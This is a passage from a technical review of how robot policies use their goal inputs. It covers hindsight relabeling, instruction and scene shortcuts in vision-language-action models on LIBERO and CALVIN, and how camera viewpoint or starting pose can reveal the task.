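A vision-language model can do much of the labelling. *Robotic Skill Acquisition via Instruction Augmentation with Vision-Language Models* (2022) presents DIAL, which uses CLIP, a network that scores how well an image and a text match. The researchers fine-tuned CLIP on 5,600 episodes that people had described. They then gathered 18,719 candidate instructions from those descriptions and from GPT-3, a language model, and used CLIP to choose labels for another 80,000 episodes. One version of DIAL keeps a fixed number of the best-matching candidates, and the other keeps every candidate that scores above a threshold. GPT-3's suggestions could be fairly loose because CLIP was supposed to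 filter out those that didn't fit.

How much information hindsight labels add depends on whether they distinguish episodes in which the robot acts differently. Suppose a dataset contains 100 episodes labeled "tidy the table", and the robot goes for the cup first in half of them and the sponge first in the other half. The original label gives no information about the first move. New labels that name the first object give 1 bit, so relabeling recovers goal information that the original labels left out. If the robot always goes for the cup first, new labels add no information about that move.

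Wrong labels reduce whatever information the goal input carries, just as swapped instructions do. CAST also begins by describing what the robot did, but in its navigation tests, a policy trained on those descriptions alone did much worse than one also trained on generated movements.

### Learning from goals the agent missed

With hindsight relabeling, imitation trains the policy only on goals that the agent reached. If every recorded episode in a corridor goes right, the training data never include a goal at the left end, so training never penalizes the policy for going right when given that goal.

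Value learning can use the same recordings to discourage this. It estimates Q(s, a, g), the total future reward expected after taking action a in state s when the goal is g. The basic update moves this estimate towards

r(s′, g) + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′, g),

where s′ is the next state. A designer can relabel the rightward steps with the left-end goal even though no episode reached it. Each step then earns −1 and takes the agent further from the goal, so the estimated value of going right falls. An agent that can still experiment may then try going left and discover that it works. With a fixed set of recordings, the agent has learned only that going right is bad for this goal, and its estimate for going left remains a guess.

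A missed goal doesn't always count against an action, because the update includes the value of the next state. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (Matthews, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a walk to the supermarket that passes the dentist and a road known to lead to the gym. The walk is a successful example for the dentist and a negative one for the office. It is also useful for reaching the gym, although the walker never got there.

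*Hindsight Policy Gradients* (Rauber, Ummadisingu and colleagues, 2017) brought relabeling to reinforcement-learning methods that adjust action probabilities directly. The method weights each reward by how likely the episode's actions would have been under the new goal compared with the original one. In the paper's sparse-reward setting, a goal that the episode never reached brings no reward, so it contributes nothing to the update.

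#### Comparing imitation with value learning

*Understanding Hindsight Goal Relabeling from a Divergence Minimization Perspective* (Zhang and Stadie, 2022) compared imitation and value learning on five simulated tasks, with neither method given the true reward. For value learning, a relabeled goal counted as reached only if it was the very next state. The table shows average success over five training runs.

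| Task | Imitation | Value learning | Both | Value learning with selective imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving through four rooms | 78.3% | 86.4% | 82.9% | 96.3% |
| Landing a spacecraft | 50.0% | 50.8% | 35.3% | 57.6% |
| Pushing a puck | 44.7% | 54.6% | 52.6% | 66.0% |
| Opening a door | 19.1% | 83.8% | 76.4% | 88.6% |
| Turning a valve | 16.8% | 20.2% | 16.9% | 27.9% |

Value learning did far better at opening the door. It also led by about 8 points in the four rooms and 10 points with the puck, although the puck results varied a lot between runs. On the other two tasks, the gaps were smaller than the variation between runs. Adding imitation of every relabeled action lowered the average on all five tasks. Zhang and Stadie argue that this is because relabeled episodes are often poor demonstrations. If an agent wanders around a room before reaching a corner, imitating the relabeled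 episode teaches it every detour as the right way to get there. Their own method imitates an action only when, according to the value estimates, it brings the agent sufficiently closer to the goal. This method had the highest average on every task.

These results measure skill, and a policy can fail to open a door while still responding to its goal. In *GCHR*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2025) address the gap in the data more directly. They point out that relabeled imitation has no action to suggest when no episode has reached the goal from a given state. Their method instead uses the actions that the policy would take towards other goals visited in the episode, which encourages the agent to try more actions. But if the method picks those other goals without regard to the requested one, it suggests the same actions for every goal, and any difference in behavior between goals has to come from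 the value estimates.

### Updating on every goal at once

Relabeling each step with every possible goal would include all the missed goals, but the computation grows with the number of goals. Matthews and colleagues avoid most of this computation by changing the network. An ordinary goal-conditioned network receives one goal and outputs a value for each action. Theirs, called LEO, receives only the observation and outputs a value for every combination of goal and action. The agent then reads off the values for the goal it was given.

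The tests of LEO used 512 goals in Craftax, a survival game that generates a new world for each episode. The goals included holding five pieces of wood and standing next to a zombie. LEO trained 34% more slowly than a method that updates on one goal at a time. Ordinary relabeling with all 512 goals was 264 times slower than LEO.

LEO had a higher average success rate than the single-goal methods and Hindsight Experience Replay on the full game, but did worse on some easy goals. The researchers suspect that the network has to divide its capacity among all 512 goals, even though the agent needs only one at a time. They therefore trained an ordinary goal-conditioned network alongside LEO and combined the two, which worked better than LEO alone. After a billion steps, one combined version crafted a stone pickaxe in 87% of attempts and collected coal in 57%, but collected iron in only 1%. In a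 simpler version of the game with 136 goals, a standard method that learned only from the requested goal beat LEO, and the best combined version was only slightly ahead of the rest.

In the simpler game, Hindsight Experience Replay worked best when it added one random goal and one achieved goal to each step. This suggests that goals the agent may have missed are useful alongside those it reached. In the full game, a combined version of LEO did about as well when each update covered a random 60% of the goals as when it covered all of them.

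The game itself also makes the goal necessary. The program draws goals separately from the generated world, so the opening scene doesn't reveal them. When the agent achieves a goal, it gets a new one in the same state, so an agent holding wood beside a table could next get any of many different goals. Similar states can therefore occur with different goals, as with the switches in ReSteer, although here the goal changes only after the agent achieves it. LEO has no goal input to ignore, but it could still choose the same action for every goal. Training discourages this by scoring each goal with its own reward.

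### Starting from a policy that ignores its goal

When an agent collects its own data, a goal-blind policy can reinforce itself. For example, a policy that always moves right produces only rightward episodes. Relabeling turns these into successful examples of reaching places on the right, and imitating them teaches the policy to keep moving right. As in the one-path case, the data contain zero goal information, however many labels the agent uses.

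Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure*, tested whether a policy can unlearn a habit of ignoring its goal. Before the main training, they trained each policy for ten updates to choose the action "right" whatever the goal. The agent then had to learn to reach goals spread evenly over a flat area. Policies trained with goal-conditioned supervised learning (GCSL) or a weighted version of it never unlearned the habit.

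GCSL-NF uses each episode twice. It relabels the episode with goals the agent reached and imitates the actions, as GCSL does, and it also evaluates the actions against the original goal. If the episode ended far from that goal, training lowers the estimated chance that those actions lead to it. The method needs no reward or built-in distance measure. A second network learns which states are close by treating states a few steps apart in the same episode as near, and states further apart or from different episodes as far.

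GCSL-NF recovered almost completely from the rightward bias. In ordinary training on a task where a robot arm pushes a puck in an area one unit across, it left the puck an average of 0.078 units from the target, compared with 0.306 for GCSL. The gap was smaller on simple navigation without obstacles, where GCSL-NF averaged 0.085 and GCSL 0.187, and two other methods did slightly better than GCSL-NF.

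Keeping the original goal was not always sufficient or necessary to break the habit. Deep Q-learning with Hindsight Experience Replay also trains on the original goal, but it did not recover. In this experiment's settings, it took a random action only once in 1,000 steps, or about once in 20 episodes, so it may have had too few chances to discover an alternative. Contrastive goal-conditioned reinforcement learning recovered without using the original goal. It compares the states an episode reached with states from other episodes, which also gives the agent examples of goals that its actions didn't lead to.

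This is the closest any of these relabeling studies comes to measuring observation shortcuts, but it isn't a direct test because the researchers created the habit themselves and it was the same everywhere, whereas a scene shortcut depends on what the agent observes. A direct test would train the same policy with and without relabeling, once on recordings that follow a single path in each scene and once on recordings that fork. It would then change the goal in a fixed scene and record which goal the agent pursued. For imitation, the entropy calculation predicts that relabeling will not help on the single-path recordings, however many goals it adds.

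## Moving the objects while the goal stays the same

A policy can depend entirely on its goal input without having learned what the words refer to. If the milk is in the same place in every demonstration, the policy can learn "milk" as the name of that place, and it will fetch the milk correctly until someone moves it. This is the instruction shortcut, and adding more goals to the same layout doesn't prevent it.

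The calculation used for the goal input also works the other way round. Consider only the choice of where to reach, and suppose a layout-blind policy receives the goal but can't see where the objects are. Its loss can't fall below H(A|G). Seeing the layout can lower the loss by up to

H(A|G) − H(A|O,G) = I(A;O|G).

This is close to zero when each instruction always leads to the same place. To raise it, the dataset needs demonstrations that pair the same instruction with several layouts requiring different movements.

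### Two target places in LIBERO-Object

*VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions* (2025) points out that LIBERO-Object has ten instructions but only two target places, the centre of the scene in five tasks and the top right in the other five. An agent therefore needs at most 1 bit from the instruction to know where to reach. The models tested in the paper kept their success rates when the instruction named the wrong object, as long as that object's usual place was the same as the target's. When the target was moved anywhere else, every model failed. The arm went to the target's old place, picked up whatever was there and dropped it in the basket.

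Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, saw similar behavior with a bottle of salad dressing. When they replaced the bottle with alphabet soup, the robot grasped the soup. When they removed the bottle, it grasped at the air where the bottle usually stood. Their benchmark's position test rearranges the objects but keeps the instruction. On the Goal suite, OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded in this test, and π0.5 succeeded in 38% of episodes.

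The benchmark's released code has a fault, but it doesn't affect the position test. Chen and colleagues, who described the instruction shortcut in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, report that the code gave the policy the original instruction even in tests meant to change it. Scores on those tests are unreliable unless the researchers corrected the fault.

These failures don't show which shortcut is responsible. When only the target moves, the scene and the instruction both point to its old place.

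### Which models follow the scene and which the instruction

In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) separated the two shortcuts by running six VLAs on five LIBERO-Object tasks and recording where the gripper first closed. In one test, they swapped the requested object with another and kept the instruction. In the other, they kept the scene and asked for a different object.

The second test uses scenes chosen so that three kinds of policy would go to different places. A policy that follows the scene goes to the original target's location. A policy that has learned a location for each word goes to where the newly named object usually stands, though something else is there now. A policy that connects the word to the image goes to the newly named object.

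| Model | Episodes per test | After a swap: object's old place | New request: scene's usual target | New request: named object's usual place | New request: named object itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 200 | 167 | 30 | 0 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 199 | 3 | 191 | 0 |
| π0 | 200 | 197 | 0 | 197 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 121 | 36 | 157 | 2 |

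OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA mostly took the scene shortcut, and the three π models mostly took the instruction shortcut. Changing the instruction clearly changed where the π models went, so they would have passed a test that only checked for a change in behavior. But they almost never went to the object the instruction named. This may explain part of Xie and Alanwar's result on LIBERO-Object, where a changed instruction often led π0.5 to complete neither the new task nor the old one.

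The instruction shortcut can also lead to success. On LIBERO-PRO's ten Object tasks with a changed target, π0 reached the requested object in 10% of episodes. All of these successes came from one task, where it reached the soup every time, probably because the soup was in its usual place in that scene.

### Two routes from the instruction to the arm

π0.5 was the only model that sometimes reached the swapped object, in 42 of 200 episodes. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues looked at attention, the mechanism by which one part of the network reads information from another. They measured how strongly the words for an object read from the part of the image that showed it. After they moved the object, this attention was 6.4 times the image average in π0.5, and between 0.8 and 1.5 times in the four other models they measured. π0.5 therefore seems to locate the moved object, even though its arm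 usually goes elsewhere.

This difference existed before fine-tuning on LIBERO. π0, π0-FAST and π0.5 all started from the same vision-language model, but after general robot training, only π0.5 still had this link between names and objects.

The instruction can affect π0.5's actions through two pathways. In the grounding pathway, information from the instruction passes into the image representation and from there to the action part of the network. In the direct pathway, it passes straight from the instruction to the action part. Zhang and colleagues blocked each pathway in turn and repeated the swap test.

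| Pathway blocked | Reached the moved object | Closed at its old place | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 29 of 200 | 119 | 15 |
| Grounding | 0 of 200 | 112 | 5 |
| Direct | 64 of 200 | 61 | 81 |
| Both | 4 of 200 | 86 | 8 |

The researchers did not count reaches in two of the five tasks, because the swap put the requested object at the suite's other usual target place, where a shortcut could have led the arm by chance. With those reaches included, blocking the direct pathway raised the total from 43 to 104.

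When the object was moved, the arm needed the grounding pathway to reach it, while the direct pathway steered the arm toward the object's old position. In the original scenes, the arm still reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes with the direct pathway blocked, and in 213 of 250 with the grounding pathway blocked. Either pathway is usually enough when the object is in its original position, so training on the demonstrations does little to make the network rely on one over the other.

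A further test shows that the direct pathway can carry a memorised location. In a scene where the task was to fetch the orange juice, the researchers gave the action part an instruction for a different object, while the image part still received the original. The gripper then closed at the other object's usual location in 16 of 50 episodes. It never did so when the action part received the original instruction or no instruction.

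The separation isn't perfect, because the instruction representation also contains information from the image. With both pathways blocked, so that no instruction could reach the actions, the gripper still closed at the old place in 86 of 200 episodes. π0.5 therefore seems to rely partly on the scene shortcut as well.

π0 never reached the moved object, whether or not the direct pathway was blocked. Weakening a shortcut helps only if the network has a better source of information to use instead.

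Zhang and colleagues used these findings to design a correction that runs at test time and needs no new training. It amplifies the effect of the grounding pathway and subtracts that of the direct pathway. On LIBERO-PRO's Object swaps, it raised π0.5's success from 16.6% to 40.8%, while average success on the original LIBERO tasks fell from 96.7% to 95.2%. Amplifying the whole instruction, as Fang and colleagues' guidance method does, can strengthen the shortcut. With that method, π0.5 reached the moved soup in five of 50 episodes, down from 21, and most of the time it grasped the butter now in the soup's old place.

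### Varying placement during training

In *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026) tested whether more varied training layouts would produce a policy that finds the named object. The Naver Labs Europe study used a simulated table with an apple, an orange, a Rubik's cube, a mug and a marker. The instruction was always to grasp one of these objects. The demonstrations came from reinforcement-learning agents that had access to the objects' exact positions.

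At the first three difficulty levels, each object stayed within its own region of the table, while at the last it could be anywhere. The researchers trained SmolVLA separately at each level and ran 100 test episodes. "Reach" means the gripper ended within 5 cm of the requested object.

| Placement | Area for each object | Success | Grasped any object | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small jitter | 4 × 6 cm | 90% | 98% | 100% |
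| Medium jitter | 8 × 12 cm | 37% | 48% | 93% |
| Large jitter | 12 × 16 cm | 41% | 50% | 100% |
| Fully random | 35 × 50 cm, shared | 2% | 12% | 4% |

Small jitter is close to the variation in LIBERO, and SmolVLA scores similarly on both. Its fall to 2% under random placement suggests that much of its success depended on each object having its own region, although random placement also makes the task physically harder.

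#### How much of the drop comes from difficulty

The drop from 90% to 37% seems to come mostly from failed grasps. With medium jitter, the gripper still ended near the right object in 93% of episodes, but it grasped something in only 48%.

SmolVLA struggled with fully random placement even when there was only one object on the table, succeeding in 15% of episodes and reaching the object in 38%. If it were equally skilled with five objects and chose one at random, it would succeed about 3% of the time, close to the 2% measured. A large part of the drop from 90% was therefore not caused by failure to understand the instruction.

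Emukpere and colleagues conclude that the failures with several objects come from choosing the target rather than from execution, but their results with two objects don't fully fit this. If SmolVLA chose between the objects at random and executed as well as it did with one object, it would succeed 7.5% of the time, but it succeeded only 2% of the time. It also grasped any object in only 4% of episodes, compared with 24% when there was one object, so the second object made grasping worse too. An uncertain policy may head for a point between two objects, though the study didn't test this.

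Increasing the number of demonstrations with random layouts from 10,000 to 100,000 didn't help SmolVLA, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the training run may have been too short. The default run draws 30,000 batches of 128 examples, or 3.84 million in total, while 100,000 demonstrations of 50 steps each contain 5 million steps. If the larger run used the default, it ended before the network could have seen every step once.

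#### Held-out pairings

Another experiment in the study largely removes the problem of difficulty. The researchers went back to small jitter and let each object appear in three of the five regions during training. They then tested the policy with each object in its other two regions. The policy had seen every object and every region, but not these combinations.

| Pairing of object and region | Success | Grasped any object | Reach |
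|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 44% | 57% | 100% |
| Held out | 0% | 31% | 2% |

The fall in reach from 100% to 2% is more informative than the fall in success. The arm had already practiced moving to all five regions, so it was able to reach the held-out ones. Choosing a region at random would have been right about 20% of the time, so a score of 2% suggests that the policy had learned where each object could be and kept going to those regions.

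On pairings of object and place seen in training, SmolVLA always reached the right one of an object's three regions. It must therefore have used the image as well as the instruction, perhaps by recognising familiar arrangements, rather than learning one place per word. So varying the layout can still leave a shortcut if some combinations of object and place never occur.

### Equivariant Counterfactual Training

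Chen and colleagues' method, Equivariant Counterfactual Training (ECT), trains the policy on pairs of demonstrations that share an instruction but differ in layout and correct action. "Equivariant" means that the action changes with the scene. CAST instead keeps the image and changes the instruction.

#### What the robot does when it fails

Before designing the method, the researchers changed either the instruction or the layout in 381 test episodes and had an annotator label what π0.5 did. It performed the original task in 52% of episodes, another task from the training data in 15%, and a mixture of tasks in 1%. It followed or nearly followed the change in 27% and made no coherent movement in 4%. When they left out 90 episodes in which the usual behavior could still be correct, the share of familiar behavior rose to 87%.

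Such failures look skilful because the robot still uses its cameras. In nine episodes, the researchers swapped the named object with another and then shifted that other object by 10 cm. The arm followed the wrong object to its shifted position every time, so it wasn't replaying fixed coordinates. The instruction seems to select a familiar target area, and vision then guides the arm to whatever is there.

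This helps explain why π0.5 did well when Ide and colleagues shifted the target slightly but much worse on LIBERO-PRO's position tests. A policy can follow a small shift without recognising the object. Swapping two objects is a better test because it puts the wrong object in the familiar place.

#### Building the pairs

In LIBERO, the researchers build the second demonstration of each pair from the first:

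1. **Transform the scene.** A program mirrors the positions of the objects, shifts some of them, or does both. The instruction stays the same.
2. **Transform the path.** It applies the matching change to the path of the gripper.
3. **Replay it.** A controller follows the new path in the simulator. The program keeps the attempt only if it completes the task, and records the movements the arm actually made.
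4. **Train on both together.** Each training update includes the original demonstration and its partner.

If the original has observation O and action A, and its partner has O′ and A′, the loss for the pair is

loss(O, G, A) + loss(O′, G, A′).

Each term is the ordinary imitation loss. If the two layouts are equally common and need different first moves, I(A;O|G) is 1 bit for that move.

#### Results on position swaps

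The researchers trained three versions of π0.5 for the same number of steps, with three training runs each. The table shows success on LIBERO-PRO's position swaps.

| Training data | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 52.7% | 38.3% | 41.3% | 12.7% | 36% |
| With transformed copies, sampled separately | 72.1% | 71.1% | 51.8% | 29.5% | 56% |
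| With transformed copies, trained in pairs | 74.4% | 70.8% | 55.5% | 34.7% | 59% |

The new layouts account for about 20 of the 23 points gained, and pairing accounts for the rest. The paired version also did about as well as before, or slightly better, on the original tasks. None of the test layouts closely matched a transformed training layout. More demonstrations of the original kind didn't have the same effect. In separate single runs, using all of the original data instead of a quarter barely changed success on swaps in three suites and lowered it in the Object suite.

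Some of the remaining failures have other causes. In six of the 20 Goal and Spatial swap tasks, all ten methods that Zhang and colleagues compared failed in every episode. In five of those six, π0.5 reached the target in at least 60% of episodes, so the problem came later in the task.

ECT helped much less when the goal changed, raising average success from 21% to 28%. When the instruction named a new destination in a Spatial scene, the kind of change that π0.5 always failed in LangGap, the official π0.5 still completed the original placement in 29 of 30 episodes, while the ECT version did so in three. But when the instruction named a different object, both versions still picked up the bowl. These results fit the training data, where the same destination words appear with different places. Every Spatial instruction names a black bowl, so moving the bowl around doesn't teach the policy that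 another object could be the target.

#### Pairs that already exist

CALVIN's training scenes have the same drawer, slider, switch and button in different positions, so one instruction needs different movements in different scenes. Chen and colleagues paired demonstrations from these scenes, using only existing ones, and tested π0.5 in a scene absent from training. It completed five tasks in a row in 76% of test sequences, up from 58%.

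Pairing contributed more in CALVIN than in LIBERO, but the reason is unclear. Pairing changes which demonstrations appear together, how often training uses different demonstrations, and the random noise, which the two halves of a pair share. Each CALVIN result comes from a single training run, so some of the gap may be due to chance.

#### A fixed budget on a real robot

The real-robot experiment is closer to the choice a data collector faces. The researchers recorded 400 demonstrations of putting one of four objects in a box, all in one layout. They recorded another 400 spread evenly over four layouts, the original and three mirrored versions.

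| Test | One layout | Four layouts | Four layouts, trained in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original layout | 40 of 40 | 37 of 40 | 37 of 40 |
| New positions | 3 of 40 | 30 of 40 | 35 of 40 |
| Two cans swapped | 4 of 20 | 12 of 14 | 20 of 20 |

Most of the gain on new positions came from the four layouts. The further rise from 30 to 35 is small enough to be due to chance. Part of the gain may also come from practice at reaching more of the table, which would help even if the policy got no better at using its instructions.

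The swap test largely rules out that explanation. The one-layout policy had practiced picking up a can in both positions, but it succeeded in only 4 of 20 trials when the two cans changed places. For this test, the researchers retrained the four-layout policies without the swapped layout, so none of the policies had seen it.

### The scene must show which action is right

An early version of ECT, which mirrored the LIBERO-Object scenes front to back, reduced the policy's success on the original tasks from 94% to 24%. Other transformations didn't cause this drop.

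| Layouts added to the Object data | Success on the original tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 94.2% |
| Mirrored front to back | 23.8% |
| Mirrored left to right | 93.2% |
| Mirrored front to back, then shifted | 97.4% |

Front-to-back mirroring changes where the arm has to go, but it leaves the most prominent objects in similar parts of the camera image. Chen and colleagues argue that the network couldn't easily tell the two scenes apart. The same instruction was now paired with two different correct movements, so it no longer predicted the action, and the images were too similar to predict it instead. A left-to-right mirror or an added shift moves the prominent objects to other parts of the image, so the network can use the image to determine which movement is correct.

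If the network had treated the two scenes as identical and picked one movement at random, it should have been right about half the time. It may have scored lower because the policy makes a new choice every few steps and can switch between the two movements within an episode.

The objects had moved, so the images contained the information. I(A;O|G) measures what an ideal observer could learn from the layout, and a particular network can extract less than that from its cameras. Before collecting much data, a designer can check for this problem by training a small classifier on the same camera views to tell the layouts apart.

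Distinguishable layouts didn't guarantee success on swaps. In these early single-suite runs, the versions that kept their original skills succeeded on at most 7.6% of Object swaps. The later models, trained on all four suites with a different fine-tuning method, reached about 71%.

### A design that needs both inputs

The smallest dataset in which a policy needs both the goal and the layout has two objects and two places. Suppose milk and soup stand on the left and right of a table. The correct first move is:

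| Instruction | Milk left, soup right | Soup left, milk right |
|---|---|---|
| "Pick up the milk" | Left | Right |
| "Pick up the soup" | Right | Left |

If all four combinations of instruction and layout are equally common, the correct direction can't be predicted from either input alone, but the two together determine it. Leaving out combinations makes one or both inputs less necessary. In the next table, the demonstrated combinations are equally common, and the test scores are for the same mix.

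| Demonstrations | Goal information, I(A;G\|O) | Layout information, I(A;O\|G) | Best score without the goal | Best score without the layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both goals, first layout only | 1 bit | 0 bits | 50% | 100% |
| Milk only, both layouts | 0 bits | 1 bit | 100% | 50% |
| All but soup in the second layout | 0.67 bits | 0.67 bits | 67% | 67% |
| All four combinations | 1 bit | 1 bit | 50% | 50% |

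The first row is a small version of LIBERO-Goal and permits the instruction shortcut. The second row permits the scene shortcut. To fit the third row's data perfectly, a policy needs both inputs, but it could learn to go right in every case except milk in the first layout. It would then go the wrong way when asked for soup in the second layout. SmolVLA's failure on held-out pairings is a larger version of this problem.

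A network could still memorise the four combinations as separate cases. Using more objects and places makes this harder, and with random placement, layouts hardly ever repeat. The drawback, seen in the Naver Labs results, is that the robot also has to learn to find and grasp each object anywhere on the table.

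## Camera, background and other cues that still reveal the task

Even when milk and soup each appear equally often in both places on a table, other cues in the dataset can reveal the goal. Suppose an operator records all the milk demonstrations in the morning and all the soup demonstrations in the afternoon, after someone bumps the camera. The agent can then identify the instruction from the slight change of view, and the goal entropy falls from 1 bit to zero. Lighting, a tablecloth or the arm's starting pose can have the same effect. These are nuisance factors, which vary between recordings but don't affect the correct action.

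### Fragmented datasets

The largest robot datasets merge recordings from many laboratories, each with its own room, cameras and tasks. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) studied 27 sub-datasets of Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of over a million episodes. They also tested three policies trained on the collection in SimplerEnv, giving them the BridgeData instruction "put the spoon on the towel". All three went to pick up a Coke can, a task found only in Fractal. BridgeData and Fractal are the two collections on which Lian and colleagues ran their goal-blind comparison.

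To measure variety, the researchers used pretrained vision networks to turn the first image of each episode into a list of numbers, scaled to length 1. The diversity of a sub-dataset is

diversity = 1 / average of exp(−t‖u − v‖²),

where u and v are two images from that sub-dataset and t sets how close they must be to count as similar. If all the images are identical, the diversity is 1, and it rises as they spread out. Disparity uses the same formula with u and v from different sub-datasets. A dataset is fragmented when images are alike within each sub-dataset but differ between them.

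The robot sub-datasets were far less diverse than image collections such as ImageNet. Even *DROID* (2024), which 50 people recorded aiming for variety, was several orders of magnitude less diverse. The disparity result depends on the value of t. Most of the images show indoor tabletops, so they are never very far apart, but images from different sub-datasets are rarely very close either.

Only 165 of 182,158 tasks appeared in more than one sub-dataset. The count seems to treat each distinct instruction as a separate task, so it probably misses some shared tasks that laboratories worded differently. Even so, a policy that recognises the laboratory can rule out most other tasks.

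### What the formula measures

Xing and colleagues model the problem with two equally large sub-datasets. Let u be what matters for the task, such as the instruction, and v a nuisance factor, such as the viewpoint. The two are independent within each sub-dataset, and no value of either occurs in both. The normalised mutual information is

2 I(u;v) / (H(u) + H(v)),

which is 0 if u and v are independent and 1 if each determines the other. In this model it equals 4/(C + 4), where C is the sum of the four internal entropies, H(u₁) + H(u₂) + H(v₁) + H(v₂).

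Not knowing which sub-dataset an episode came from adds 1 bit to the average entropy within the sub-datasets, so H(u) = (H(u₁) + H(u₂))/2 + 1, and likewise for v. The viewpoint identifies the sub-dataset but reveals nothing else about the task, so I(u;v) is exactly 1 bit. Substituting these values gives 2/(C/2 + 2), or 4/(C + 4).

Suppose each laboratory has four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints. Each internal entropy is 2 bits, C is 8, and the result is 4/12, or one third.

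| In each sub-dataset | C | Normalised mutual information | Goal entropy given the viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 task, 1 viewpoint | 0 | 1 | 0 bits |
| 1 task, 4 viewpoints | 4 | 0.5 | 0 bits |
| 4 tasks, 1 viewpoint | 4 | 0.5 | 2 bits |
| 4 tasks, 4 viewpoints | 8 | 0.33 | 2 bits |

The normalised score falls as C grows, but the mutual information stays at 1 bit. Extra viewpoints lower the score as much as extra tasks do, although only extra tasks raise the goal entropy. If each laboratory has one task, the viewpoint reveals the goal completely, however many viewpoints there are. A low score therefore doesn't show that a policy needs its instructions.

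Xing and colleagues also derive an upper bound that reaches zero when the sub-datasets share every task and viewpoint. Their proof works only if the shared values are equally common in both sub-datasets. Suppose two laboratories both record drawer and cup tasks with left and right cameras. One uses the drawer in 90% of episodes and, independently, the left camera in 90%. The other uses each in 10%. The laboratories share every task and viewpoint, so the bound is zero, but in the merged data the camera still gives 0.32 bits of information about the task, enough to guess it correctly 82% of the time.

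### Tying the viewpoint to the task

To test the idea, the researchers adapted LIBERO-Spatial, removing one of its two bowls so that the tasks differed only in where the remaining bowl started. They filmed one group of bowl positions from one range of camera angles and a second group from another, with 200 demonstrations per task. They then swapped the ranges. Human reviewers scored each trial 1 if the robot clearly did what the viewpoint suggested, 0.5 if the behavior was ambiguous and 0 if there was no sign of the shortcut.

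π0 and MiniVLA, a smaller VLA, relied less on the shortcut when the training data had a wider range of angles within each group, a smaller gap between the two ranges, or more bowl positions per group. The shortcut score fell before success rose, so the policies stopped following the viewpoint before they learned to do the task from the new angles.

Adding viewpoints lowered performance when each viewpoint was used for only one task. Going from two viewpoints to ten, one for each of the ten tasks, reduced MiniVLA's success on swapped views to zero. When five tasks share each of two viewpoints, the viewpoint provides only 1 of the 3.3 bits needed to identify the task, but when each task has its own viewpoint, it provides all 3.3.

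The scene has only one bowl, so the image shows where to reach and the instruction is redundant. These experiments show that a policy can follow the camera viewpoint instead of an object's visible position, but they don't measure how well it uses an instruction it needs.

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports the same failure in another VLA, which never completed the requested task from a swapped view and had a shortcut score of 0.73. The paper's method trains the policy to predict a summary of the coming frames that leaves out viewpoint and appearance. This raised success to 58% and cut the shortcut score to 0.05. A comparison model trained with the same artificially varied images, but without separating the task from its appearance, still never succeeded. Visual variety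 in the earlier training data did not undo the link between view and task in the task's own demonstrations.

### When the camera overrides the instruction

Xing and colleagues' real-robot test makes the instruction necessary. A tissue bag and a snack bag both lay on the table in every demonstration. Only the left camera recorded the 20 demonstrations of putting the tissue bag on a plate, and only the right camera recorded the 20 with the snack bag. They fine-tuned π0 on this data and tested each instruction with the other camera, running ten trials for each pairing of instruction and camera.

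| Training data | Shortcut score | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 0.6 | 20% |
| With a third object, recorded from both cameras | 0 | 75% |
| With generated images from the other camera | 0.15 | 55% |

Adding the third object worked well even though the training data still contained no demonstrations of the tissue bag from the right camera. If half of each camera's demonstrations involve the third object, the goal entropy given the camera rises from zero to 1 bit, so the policy has to use the instruction with either camera. Some of the gain may also come from extra training with both cameras.

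The generated images come from ZeroNVS, a model that redraws a scene from a new angle. In principle they remove the link between view and task completely, because each instruction appears with both views. But every right-hand view of the tissue-bag task is generated, while the snack-bag task also has real ones. A network that can detect traces of generation could still infer the task, though the study didn't test this.

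In another test, the training data paired a banana with a yellow tablecloth and the left camera, and a watermelon with a bare table and the right camera. The researchers then swapped the fruits between the recorded scenes, pasting each one where the other had been so that the recorded movement stayed correct. The shortcut score fell from 0.8 to about 0.25.

### The robot's starting pose

Changing the camera images doesn't hide cues in the robot's own joint angles, which many policies also receive. *Policy-Induced Hand Priors in Humanoid Dual-Arm Manipulation* (Jung and Park, 2026) describes a humanoid robot that picks up an apple with either hand. An early dataset of 306 episodes had two starting poses, one for apples on the left and one for apples on the right. Apples in the middle could appear with either pose. Jung and Park replaced this dataset with 304 episodes from eight starting poses,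 each used equally often for left and right.

Average success over six test poses rose from 5.8% to 63.3% with a head camera alone, and from 14.2% to 72.5% with added wrist cameras. The new data also cover more poses, so breaking the link isn't the only possible cause of the improvement. The robot's task never changed, so the pose was overriding the sight of the apple rather than an instruction.

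The cue can be as small as the values of two joints. From one unfamiliar pose, a policy trained on the eight-pose data tried to use its right hand in seven of eight trials, often when the apple was on the left. When Jung and Park replaced the values of two right-arm joints with those from a similar pose, the policy tried to use its right hand in none of four trials. The reverse change raised right-hand attempts from none of 12 trials to all seven. Changing the values of two other joints had no such effect.

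### Why some models take the shortcut and others don't

In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) compared models trained on the same data, using pairs of tasks with added cues that revealed the task. In LIBERO-Spatial, each of two tasks had its own viewpoint. In RoboTwin, a robot moved a cube to a mat on the left or right, with a brown background for left and a white one for right. On a real robot, a purple cup went left and a green cup went right. In a harder version, a blue towel also lay in the background of the purple-cup demonstrations. They then tested the models with the pairings swapped, for example by asking for the left mat against a white background.

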